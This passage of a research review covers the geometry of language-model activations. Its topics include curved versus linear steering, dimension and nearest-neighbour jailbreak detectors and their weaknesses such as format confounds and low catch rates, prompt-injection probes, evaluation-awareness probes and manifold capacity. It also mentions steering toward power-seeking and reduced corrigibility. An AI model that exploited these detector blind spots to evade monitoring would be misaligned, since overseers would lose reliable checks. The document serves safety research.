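To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues computed their average distance from the curve of natural outputs. For output probabilities p and natural probabilities q, the distance is

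d = −ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 when steering along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For comparison, a distribution that puts all its probability on one answer is 0.35 away from an even split between that answer and another, and 0.93 away from a distribution that gives it only 16%. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios, and across the four tasks the straight-line distance was on average 2.8 times the distance along the curve.

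The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This makes it less likely that the curve is just a convenient way to draw the data. However, the activations came from layer 28 of 32, where the model may already have worked out most of its answer, so they should resemble the outputs to some extent anyway.

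The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curved path has an advantage only at the points in between. Someone who only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday could use either. If a behavior has just two states, such as refusing and complying, there are only two average activations to fit a curve through, and the simplest curve through two points is a straight line.

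Steering along a straight line can also change a property the researcher meant to keep fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right average and spread. The researchers treat these predictions as the model's belief about the source of the numbers. As the average rose from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Steering halfway along a straight line brought the predicted average to 500 but made the spread much too large. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

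A model's predictions can also be widely spread without steering. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from an average of 300 to an average of 700, the model's predictions adjusted quickly but stayed too spread out for about 300 more numbers. Steering along a straight path may therefore sometimes put a model into a state of uncertainty that it also reaches on its own.

### A curve used in a computation

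Researchers can use the curves for weekdays and random numbers to control the output, but neither experiment shows why a model would benefit from curved representations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a reason in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a line will end. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, "tin" fits but "aluminum" doesn't. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to keep track of the number of characters.

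Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ablating those dimensions hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

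The curve lets the model compare the current count with the line width. Attention heads compare two vectors by their dot product, which for points on a circle is largest when the points coincide. A head can rotate the curve for the count by a fixed amount, so that a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, and respond most strongly when about five characters remain. This wouldn't work if counts lay along a straight line through the origin, because the dot product with the width would keep growing with the count. Several heads use different rotations, and together they give a more precise estimate of the remaining space.

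The curve would be easy to miss with a linear probe, because one predicted the character count from the same model's activations with an R² of 0.985. The last step of the computation is also linear. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. One possibility is that refusal works similarly, with a single direction controlling the final decision and curved representations contributing to it earlier.

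### What could vary continuously in refusal and deception

A curved path matters only if the behavior has a variable with at least three ordered levels and the activations for the middle levels lie off the straight line between the extremes. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts that still need testing.

The closest test so far, *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), involves other safety-related behaviors. It uses a form of PCA that adds products of coordinates, such as x² and xy, to the original ones. A straight step in this larger space corresponds to a curved step in the original activations. The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches a behavior. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction.

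| Behavior | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But the two methods use different units for steering strength, so straight steering may have had tiny effects in Phi because the researchers applied it too weakly. Results for tone in free-form answers were mixed. In Llama, straight steering raised a rudeness score by 86 points on a 100-point scale and curved steering raised it by 26. In Phi, straight steering raised it by 61 points and curved steering by 100.

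Raval and colleagues also report that the activations are curved, but their measure can't establish this. They compress the activations with a neural network, then divide the shortest distance along the fitted surface, measured in the original space, by the straight-line distance in the compressed space. If the network shrank a flat surface by a factor of ten, the ratio would be 10. Curved steering performs better, but this doesn't show that these behaviors vary along an ordered scale, because the method uses only two classes. When the manifold is nearly flat, curved and straight paths should differ little, as *PersonaManifold* (2026) found for some pairs of personas.

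For refusal, severity of harm is a natural variable to study. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) estimates a scale of harm from models' comparisons between outcomes ranging from an extra ten-minute wait to the deaths of one hundred people. A researcher could average the activations for requests at each level of harm and check whether the averages form a curve. Responses can also vary in how harmful they are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes how OpenAI trained models to give safe answers instead of simply refusing, grades responses on four levels of harmfulness.

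However, the level of harm might have little effect on refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested an OLMo model on requests with harmful intent at four increasing levels of severity, and the model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them, respectively. In a model like this, moving along a severity curve might barely change refusal, whatever the curve's shape.

For lying, the variable could be how strongly a model believes a statement. The experiments on truth directions mostly compared true statements with false ones, which leaves out the middle of the scale. One could instead collect statements to which the model assigns probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50% and so on, and test whether steering along the resulting curve changes its confidence with fewer side effects. Sarfati and colleagues' experiment is the nearest precedent, but it covered only beliefs about lists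 of numbers, and they note that continuous variables are harder to identify in ordinary language. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from activations without labels, which could help when nobody knows the right scale in advance.

A model might also represent a prompt as a test to varying degrees, which could affect whether it behaves deceptively. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary use in six models, with AUROCs above 0.7, and that steering along the probe's direction changed how often several of the models mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) gives each prompt a continuous score by averaging its tokens' positions along one direction. This score can't reveal a curve because it reduces every activation to a position on a straight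 line.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect suspicion. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found evidence in Llama 3.1 8B that the probes may respond to the layout typical of benchmark questions. A curve fitted to the same prompts could have the same problem, so an experiment on curved steering would first need prompts that share a format but differ in how strongly they suggest an evaluation.

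## Malicious prompts detected from dimension and nearest neighbors

Prompt format can also cause errors in detectors of malicious prompts. Some researchers have built detectors that discard the activation coordinates a linear probe would use and keep only a summary of the geometry, such as the dimension of a cloud of activations or which known prompts lie nearby.

### The dimension of one prompt

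Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treat a prompt as a cloud of points at each layer, with one point for each token. They estimate each cloud's intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighboring points, using a method related to the one Cho and colleagues applied to answers. In Llama 3 8B, this gives each prompt a profile of about 32 numbers, one for each layer. A linear classifier then predicts from the profile whether the prompt is malicious.

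The researchers tested the classifier on three public datasets, with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens each. The malicious prompts include many jailbreaks, written to get around refusals. One dataset contained only malicious prompts, so the researchers took harmless prompts for it from the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The table shows accuracy on held-out prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

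| Dataset | Dimension profile | Entropy profile | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are separate models trained to detect unsafe requests. Both were at a disadvantage here because the profile classifier was trained on 80% of each dataset and they were trained on none of it. They also detect violations of a content policy, which is not quite what the labels mark. A text classifier trained on the same prompts would be a better comparison. On other collections of malicious and harmless prompts, *False Sense of Security* found that simple classifiers based on word counts were 84% to 100% accurate.

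The entropy profile comes from the tuned lens, which uses a small trained map at each layer to turn activations into predictions of the next token. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the entropy over all tokens at each layer and trained the same kind of classifier on these averages. They describe its accuracy as similar, which is true of two datasets but not of Jailbreak.

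Estimates of dimension need many points. The researchers consider them reliable from about 500 tokens, but a one-sentence request may have only 15. The main experiment left out prompts below 500 tokens, while a second included prompts of 100 to 600 tokens. At 100 to 200 tokens, the dimension profile was 79% accurate on Malicious, 89% on Attack and 60% on Jailbreak. The entropy profile was more accurate on all three datasets in every range below 500 tokens, at 88% to 98%. The Jailbreak result is the reverse of the main experiment's, and the paper doesn't explain why.

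Prompt length could also have helped the classifier. In their other analyses, Viswanathan and colleagues cut every text to 1,024 tokens because the number of points can bias the estimate. In the safety experiment, one prompt could be twice as long as another. If malicious prompts tended to be longer, the profile would partly reflect length.

### Surprise and genre

The dimension of a prompt also depends on how predictable its text is. The average surprisal of a text with N tokens is

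average surprisal = −(1/N) · [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. Across 2,244 texts from the Pile, texts with higher average surprisal had a higher dimension in all four models tested, starting in the early layers. In OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7.

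Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link with a toy case in which the model divides its probability among D tokens and every division is equally likely. The expected entropy is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D, which is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20, so average uncertainty rises as the predictions have more room to vary. In real predictions, some divisions are more likely than others, so the toy case makes the correlation plausible but doesn't prove that it must occur.

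The researchers also replaced words in Wikipedia passages with unrelated ones. Replacing 10% of the words measurably raised the dimension, which kept rising until about half the words were random. Odd wording can therefore raise the dimension of harmless text. Many jailbreaks are oddly worded, so the classifier may respond to the wording and could flag harmless text that is equally odd.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, dispute the link between dimension and surprise. They found that dimension and prediction loss were essentially uncorrelated once they controlled for length. Length can't explain the correlation in the Pile texts, which were all equally long, but the two studies used different estimators, models and texts. The two quantities can also differ for a geometric reason, since rotating the cloud of final activations changes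 which tokens the model predicts, and how confidently, without changing the cloud's dimension.

Pedashenko and colleagues found a clearer relationship between dimension and genre. Scientific and technical texts had average dimensions of about 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and essays, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order was nearly the same in three models. Genre is a particular concern for the Attack dataset because a classifier could separate jailbreaks from Pile texts by genre alone. The Pile contains many research papers, while jailbreaks often tell a story or assign the model a role.

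Viswanathan and colleagues report that the classifier transfers between their datasets, especially when trained on Malicious or Attack. This makes it less likely that its performance depends on quirks of a single dataset, but jailbreaks in different datasets may share the same style. The researchers also don't compare the profile with average surprisal alone, which would show whether the geometry adds anything.

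### Why shuffling can raise or lower dimension

Shuffling the words of a text raises the dimension of its token cloud. Earlier studies found that shuffling lowered the dimension, but they had pooled the last tokens of many prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both results with texts from the same collection.

The tokens of a coherent text share a subject and a context, so their activations have much in common. Shuffling breaks those connections and lets the activations vary more freely. The pooled cloud has one point for each prompt, so its dimension depends on how much the prompts differ from one another. Coherent prompts can differ in meaning in many ways, but shuffling largely removes this source of variation because it leaves little meaning. This is only one possible explanation. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest instead that the last tokens of shuffled prompts have less meaning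 in common, but their own account of single prompts implies that this should raise the dimension.

The dimension also differs, at about 10 for a single prompt and about 40 for the pooled cloud. A finding that malicious prompts have a low dimension could mean that the words within each prompt are closely related or that malicious prompts resemble one another, depending on which was measured. Cho and colleagues' weak result for detecting wrong answers came from a pooled cloud, so it doesn't rule out a useful signal within single prompts.

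### Nearest neighbors from layer to layer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, return to one activation per prompt, at the last token, and compare it with a fixed bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts:

1. At each layer, rank all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
2. Find the 10 nearest harmless references and average their ranks.
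3. Collect these averages into a list with one number for each layer.
4. Score how unusual the list is, using an anomaly detector trained only on lists from harmless prompts.

If the 10 nearest references are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are malicious and the next 10 are harmless, the harmless ranks are 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5. Ranks don't depend on the overall scale of the activations, which can differ greatly between layers.

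The method assumes that a jailbreak contains a harmful request but gets the model to comply as if the request were harmless. In one example, jailbreaks lay closer to malicious references in layers 16 to 20 and moved toward harmless ones after about layer 22. Harmless prompts stayed near harmless references throughout.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on ten kinds of jailbreak in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for the best of seven other detectors in each model. It had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack.

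The detector catches fewer jailbreaks when false alarms have to be rare. For one kind of jailbreak, the detector caught 93% when it flagged 5% of harmless prompts, 74% when it flagged 1%, and 19% when it flagged 0.1%. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the detector at the 1% setting would catch 74 of the 100 jailbreaks among 100,000 prompts and raise 999 false alarms.

The reference bank may also make the test easier. The researchers say that it comes from different datasets than the test prompts, but they built the jailbreaks from requests in the AdvBench dataset, which also supplied some of the malicious references, so a jailbreak could lie close to the request it was made from. The anomaly detector learns only from harmless prompts, so it could flag a jailbreak for its format, such as a long role-play or a translation into Zulu, regardless of the request it contains.

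### Trajectories in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also follow population activity along a path through state space, usually to find the rule that moves it. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* gives the simplest model:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is the state of the population, u is the input, and the matrices A and B determine the next state. With one dimension, A = 0.5 and no input, a state of 8 moves to 4, then 2, then 1.

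Such a rule can explain how a circuit computes. In an example from the *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, a one-bit memory has two stable states. An input pulse can push the activity from one state to the other, where it stays after the pulse ends. In motor cortex, activity follows similar paths on separate trials of the same task. According to *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, this led researchers to think that the changing activity generates the movement, rather than just representing quantities such as speed.

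The method of Zhang and colleagues contains no such rule. It records how near a prompt is to harmless references, but not its position, its direction of movement or what causes that movement. The anomaly detector doesn't use the order of the layers either. It treats the 32 or so ranks as separate measurements, so rearranging the layers in the same way for every prompt would change the results only by chance. High accuracy therefore shows that ranks at several depths are informative, but it doesn't show that the movement between them is. Using only the deeper half of the layers worked nearly as well as using all of them.

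One could test whether the movement of activations between layers helps detect jailbreaks by fitting a rule, using only harmless prompts, that predicts each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The rule would need different matrices at each layer, because each layer has its own weights. If the rule predicted poorly on jailbreaks, and adding the size of its error improved a detector that already had the ranks, the movement would carry information that the ranks do not.

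### Choosing the harmless prompts

How well these detectors seem to work depends heavily on the harmless prompts used. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied how entropy changes from one token to the next within a prompt. They converted activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model into predictions, then measured the fraction of steps in which the entropy fell. For example, entropies of 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 fall in three of four steps, which gives a score of 0.75. For Gemma they counted rises instead, because harmful prompts showed the opposite trend in that model.

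The table shows the average AUROC against three sets of harmful prompts. The first column uses harmless prompts from two general collections. The second uses harmless prompts from JailbreakBench on topics close to the harmful ones, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

| Model | General harmless prompts | Harmless prompts on sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
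| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

On sensitive topics, the score usually ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones, so it can't be measuring harm. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it reflects how prompts are composed. Their experiment doesn't show which aspect of composition matters, and they leave comparisons with length, topic and surprisal to future work. Some labels are also debatable. For example, one "harmless" prompt asks for an email requesting someone's login details.

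Phrasing alone can cause false alarms. *False Sense of Security* used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts with harmless content but the same grammar and length, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts and ordinary instructions, but it recognized only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When the language model rephrased these prompts without changing their meaning, the probe recognized 96% as harmless. The bread question isn't on a sensitive topic, so a control set limited to sensitive topics would miss this problem.

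Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on sensitive harmless prompts, and it flagged only 2% of them, compared with 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. But a quarter of the harmless references came from the same collection, OR-Bench, so the detector had learned to treat such prompts as normal. Adding OR-Bench prompts to other detectors' training data also reduced false alarms, though it often reduced the share of jailbreaks caught. The comparison doesn't include a version of Zhang and colleagues' detector without the OR-Bench references. A harder test would use sensitive harmless prompts from a collection that supplied none of the references.

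Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show how to build better controls. They studied AI agents that read emails, files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Standard tests compare the moment an agent reads planted text with other moments in the same conversation. Linear probes in six models had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on these tests, but a classifier using only position in the conversation and text lengths reached 0.91 to 0.98.

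For each attack, the researchers therefore made versions that kept some features and changed others. The table shows the median share that the same kind of classifier flagged after training on standard data alone and after training on standard data plus matched controls. All test cases come from applications that also appear in the training data.

| Test case | Correct response | Standard data | With matched controls |
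|---|---|---|---|
| Attack as plain text, without its usual format | Flag | 97% | 96% |
| Same moment without the attack | Ignore | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | Ignore | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | Ignore | 81% | 33% |

Each control mostly corrected one kind of mistake. Adding the same moments without attacks cut false alarms on such moments from 57% to 22%, but the classifier still flagged 89% of harmless notices in the attack's format. Adding those notices to the standard data instead reduced the share flagged from 96% to 12%.

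A fair test of the dimension and neighbor detectors would compare each jailbreak with three other prompts: a harmless request in the same template, the harmful request without the template, and a harmless request in similar plain wording. A detector of odd formats would flag both prompts with the template, while a detector of harm would flag both harmful requests. The harmless prompts should cover sensitive topics as well as ordinary ones and match the harmful prompts in length and genre. The plain requests would have to be long enough to estimate the dimension profile reliably.

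The detectors should also beat classifiers that use only length, word counts or average surprisal, and should work on collections absent from training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) holds out each of 13 collections in turn and tests probes on that collection's malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless ones. The shared pool makes the scores easier to compare, but it can't match the format of every collection, so matched controls are still needed.

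Matched controls also do not guarantee that a detector will recognize new attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their classifier in applications it had not seen, it flagged only 6% of moments without an attack, but it caught just 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 89% after training on standard data.

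## Manifold capacity and what it could measure in safety behaviors

A detector's accuracy on familiar prompts poorly predicts its accuracy on new ones. Manifold capacity, a measure from theoretical neuroscience, describes how easily categories can be separated in general, rather than how well one trained detector separates them. Researchers have applied it to brains, image classifiers and language models solving logic problems, but no published study appears to have applied it to refusal, harm or deception.

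### How many categories fit

A dog looks different from every angle, so the neural responses to it form a cloud, called a manifold. A later brain area has to distinguish the whole cloud for dogs from the whole cloud for cats. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) calculates how many such clouds a flat boundary can separate. Each cloud gets one of two labels at random, and the boundary has to put every cloud entirely on the correct side. Manifold capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension for which this is still possible.

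For single points, the capacity is 2, so a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold about 8,192 of them. At the other extreme, each cloud extends without limit in D directions. A boundary can avoid cutting through such a cloud only by running parallel to all D directions. If P clouds extend in different directions, they use up P × D of the N dimensions, and the remaining N − PD have to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) and solving gives

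P/N = 2 / (1 + 2D)

With D = 5, the capacity is 0.18, and 4,096 dimensions can hold only about 745 clouds. Clouds of finite size have capacities between the two extremes.

An experimenter has a fixed set of categories and can't keep adding more until the boundary fails, but can reduce the number of dimensions instead. The method is to project the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number at which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time, and the capacity is

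α = P / N_crit

Suppose two harmful prompts lie at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two harmless ones at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). If we project them onto a line, a threshold separates harmful from harmless when the line is within about 72 degrees of the first axis, which is true of 80% of random lines. One dimension is therefore enough, and the capacity is 2/1 = 2. If we stretch both pairs so that their second coordinates are 6 and −6, the line must be within about 27 degrees of the first axis, which is true of only 30% of random lines. Separating the pairs now takes both dimensions, so the capacity falls to 2/2 = 1.

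A linear probe makes no errors in either case, because it can use the first coordinate and ignore the second. The gap between the two classes is also the same. The probe measures separation along the best direction, while capacity measures it on average over random projections. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* draws the same contrast for neurons, where capacity reflects how many randomly chosen cells a downstream neuron would need to separate the classes. A transformer layer can read the whole residual stream through trained weights, so it is less clear why separability under random projection should matter to it.

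### What makes clouds hard to separate

The original theory assumed that clouds point in random directions and have random labels, which is rarely true of real data. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, removed both assumptions. Their framework, GLUE, computes capacity from the recorded points and the particular labels of interest, and relates it to the shape of the clouds:

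α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

The radius R is how far a cloud extends from its center, relative to the center's distance from the origin, and the dimension D is the number of directions in which it extends. If R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2, or five dimensions per category. Halving D raises the capacity to 0.4, and halving R instead raises it to 0.5.

GLUE gives more weight to the points that matter most for classification, so the dimension it measures can differ from a participation ratio. For each random projection, it finds the anchor points, which are the points on the clouds that constrain the boundary. The average of a cloud's anchor points defines its center, and their scatter around that average defines its radius and dimension.

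Capacity also falls when the clouds' centers are correlated and rises when the clouds extend in similar directions. For example, if 20 clouds all extend in the same three directions, a boundary has to run parallel to only those three, whereas it may have to run parallel to 60 if each cloud has its own three.

Chou, Kim and colleagues tested GLUE on recordings from monkeys that viewed eight kinds of object, with at least 350 images of each. Capacity rose from the image pixels to V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and again to the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage. It didn't rise with shuffled labels. The clouds' radius and dimension fell at each step. Between V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, their centers became less correlated, which raises capacity, but the clouds extended in less similar directions, which lowers it. A decoder's accuracy wouldn't reveal these opposing changes.

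In a mouse learning to classify sounds, capacity correlated with the animal's accuracy across 22 sessions (r = 0.76). Accuracy correlated less strongly with the share of individual neurons that responded selectively to the choice (r = 0.47). With shuffled labels, the correlation between capacity and accuracy was negative, so a general change in neural activity can't explain why capacity rose with accuracy.

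### Separation that comes and goes during reasoning

*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) used capacity to compare ways of prompting base language models. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked capacity through a written chain of reasoning in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 true-or-false expressions, each with 31 nested operations such as "and" and "or". The model got 99% of the final answers right when it wrote out every step and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

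For each operation, the researchers split the 256 activations into two clouds by whether the correct result was true or false. They then measured capacity at fixed points in the written solution, using a formula that replaces repeated projections:

1. Flip the sign of every activation in one class. A boundary through the origin now separates the classes if all the points lie on one side of it.
2. Form the cone of all weighted sums of these points, with weights that are zero or positive.
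3. Draw random vectors from a bell curve, find the closest point in the cone to each, and average the squared lengths of those closest points. This average is the critical dimension.

Suppose each class has one point, and after the flip the two points lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. A random vector falls inside it a quarter of the time, with an average squared length of 2. Half the time, the vector has exactly one positive coordinate, whose average square is 1. The remaining quarter of the time, the closest point in the cone is the origin, which adds nothing. The critical dimension is therefore 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, so the capacity is 2, as expected for single points.

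In Ministral, the capacity for an operation's result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, then fell close to its random baseline. It rose again, though less, when the model used the result in a later operation. Linear probes for the same result stayed above 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun, Polo and Chung infer that a probe detects information the model has retained, while capacity detects information ready for use.

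The stretched clouds in the earlier example show how both measurements can be right. If the difference between true and false becomes small compared with other variation in the activations, a trained probe can still find it, but the two clouds overlap in most random projections.

The second rise still appeared when the researchers had the model write asterisks in place of the repeated earlier result, which suggests that the rise doesn't only reflect the model preparing to write that result again. The result of the later operation could also contribute, since an "and" is true only if both of its inputs are. But that would tend to separate the two inputs along similar directions, and the researchers found consistent directions for the left and right inputs that pointed slightly away from each other.

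The same pattern appeared when Ministral judged from prose descriptions whether applicants met criteria such as a minimum age or income. It also appeared in Qwen2.5 14B and, less reliably, in gpt-oss-20b, which got 78% of the final answers right on the logic task. All of these tasks break down into a fixed tree of smaller decisions, so the result may not extend to open-ended reasoning.

The experiments don't show that the model can't use a result with low capacity. Later layers could have learned to use the same faint difference that a probe finds. One could test this by ablating that difference while capacity is low and checking whether later steps fail.

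### Predicting failure on new categories

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) used GLUE to predict how well image classifiers would transfer to new kinds of image. The researchers trained networks on ten categories, varying the design, learning rate and other settings. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations for categories not used in its training. The networks had similar accuracy on the original categories (88% to 95%), but their accuracy on the new ones could differ greatly.

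Accuracy on the original categories predicted this transfer poorly. Two better predictors were the effective dimension of the original clouds and a quantity called utility, written Ψ, which enters the fuller formula

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

Utility ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when a network has compressed its clouds inefficiently, for example by collapsing each one almost to a point. Networks with lower dimension and lower utility transferred worse. Low dimension makes the original categories easier to separate, but it can also be a warning sign for performance on new ones. The researchers suggest that these networks have specialized too narrowly, for instance by relying on grass to recognize cows.

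They then tested the rule on 20 published designs, each available in an older and a newer version. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled images used to train both. For 14 designs, dimension and utility gave the same prediction about which version would transfer better. Across nine new datasets, that prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

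However, the rule favored the older version in 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older version, without measuring any geometry, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The rule's other seven correct predictions all come from one design. The newer versions may share some change in training that hurts transfer, in which case any measure affected by that change would predict transfer well. The rule was also right in only 5 of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models than most of the other networks.

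Test accuracy was the best predictor when the researchers kept the categories the same and distorted the images, for example by adding noise. A new kind of harm resembles a new category, while a familiar harmful request in disguise is closer to a distorted image. Dimension and utility might therefore help predict performance on new kinds of harm but not on disguised requests.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) focuses on the matrix that converts a language model's final activations into token scores, and finds that the matrix's geometry does not reliably predict performance. The paper recommends comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training. It did not test manifold capacity, but its findings are another reason to interpret geometric measures cautiously.

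### What a test on harm or refusal would need

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, hope that measures like the critical dimension will help diagnose unsafe learning, but they tested these measures on arithmetic, logic and image tasks. The closest measurement on harm is in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 200 harmful prompts with 200 from an over-refusal set. It divides the squared distance between the two classes' average activations by the spread within the classes. This ratio is the same whether the same total spread lies along one direction or fifty, but capacity would usually be lower with fifty. Comparing two classes also gives only one number per layer, which can't show which kinds of harm a model is likely to misjudge.

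A capacity study would need many categories of harm, each paired with harmless requests on the same topic and in the same format. The 11 categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* and the 55 kinds of harm from Shah and colleagues could serve as starting points. GLUE could then compute the capacity for grouping the clouds into harmful and harmless. As a control, the researcher could regroup the same clouds at random, so that each group contained both harmful and harmless categories. If the real grouping had no higher capacity than the random ones, the study would provide little evidence that harm organizes the activations.

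Measuring capacity would probably require more prompts per category than the 32 and 10 those studies used, because a small sample makes a cloud look too compact, just as it lowers the participation ratio. Using many paraphrases of one request would also make the cloud look too compact.

The number of prompts also has to be equal across categories, because baseline capacity depends on it. By the result for single points, 256 randomly labeled activations need about 128 dimensions to be separated, so the baseline capacity for two classes is 2/128, or about 0.016. With 512 activations, the baseline is half that. Labels need checking too, because capacity requires every point to be on the correct side of the boundary. A few mislabeled prompts could lower capacity substantially while barely changing a probe's AUROC.

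To show that capacity is useful, a researcher would have to use it to predict something, such as the errors a model makes after safety training. Before a round of training, they could rank the harmful categories by capacity, each measured against its harmless counterpart. Afterwards, they would record which harmless requests the model wrongly refused and which harmful ones it answered. The model might make the most errors on pairs with low capacity. But for kinds of harm absent from the training, the image experiments suggest that models with unusually low-dimensional clouds for familiar harms would do worse.

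The researcher would have to choose these predictions in advance and compare them with simpler ones based on probe accuracy, the distance between averages, and refusal rates before training. With 11 categories, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level. With 55 reasonably independent categories, about 0.27 is enough.

If the predictions held up, capacity would add the most information where probe accuracy is already close to perfect. Accuracy can't rank categories that all score 99%, but their capacities may still differ. The geometric measures could also suggest why a category is at risk, for instance because its prompts vary in many directions or because its center is close to that of its harmless counterpart. But capacity describes a set of prompts, so it couldn't replace a probe for flagging individual prompts.

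Like the participation ratio, capacity couldn't show what causes a refusal, and it is hard to change without changing other properties of the clouds. One test would be to train a model to increase the capacity for separating harmful from harmless prompts and check whether its refusals change, much as Zeng and Wang trained models to make difference vectors parallel. As in their experiment, though, training with the correct labels might itself teach the model something about the task.

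## Safety directions carried from one model to another

A researcher can compare the manifold capacities of two models directly because each capacity is a single number. A refusal direction is a list of thousands of numbers, one for each coordinate of an activation. To use it in another model whose coordinates represent different things, a researcher needs a map from one activation space to the other. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare neural activity in two animals.

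### Why neuroscientists align recordings

Electrodes in two monkeys record different neurons, and the same electrodes can record different neurons months later, so the recordings can't be compared neuron by neuron. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by measuring the distances between activity patterns within each animal, then comparing the two tables of distances. Manifold alignment finds a map from one animal's activity to the other's, so a decoder trained on one animal can be tested on the other.

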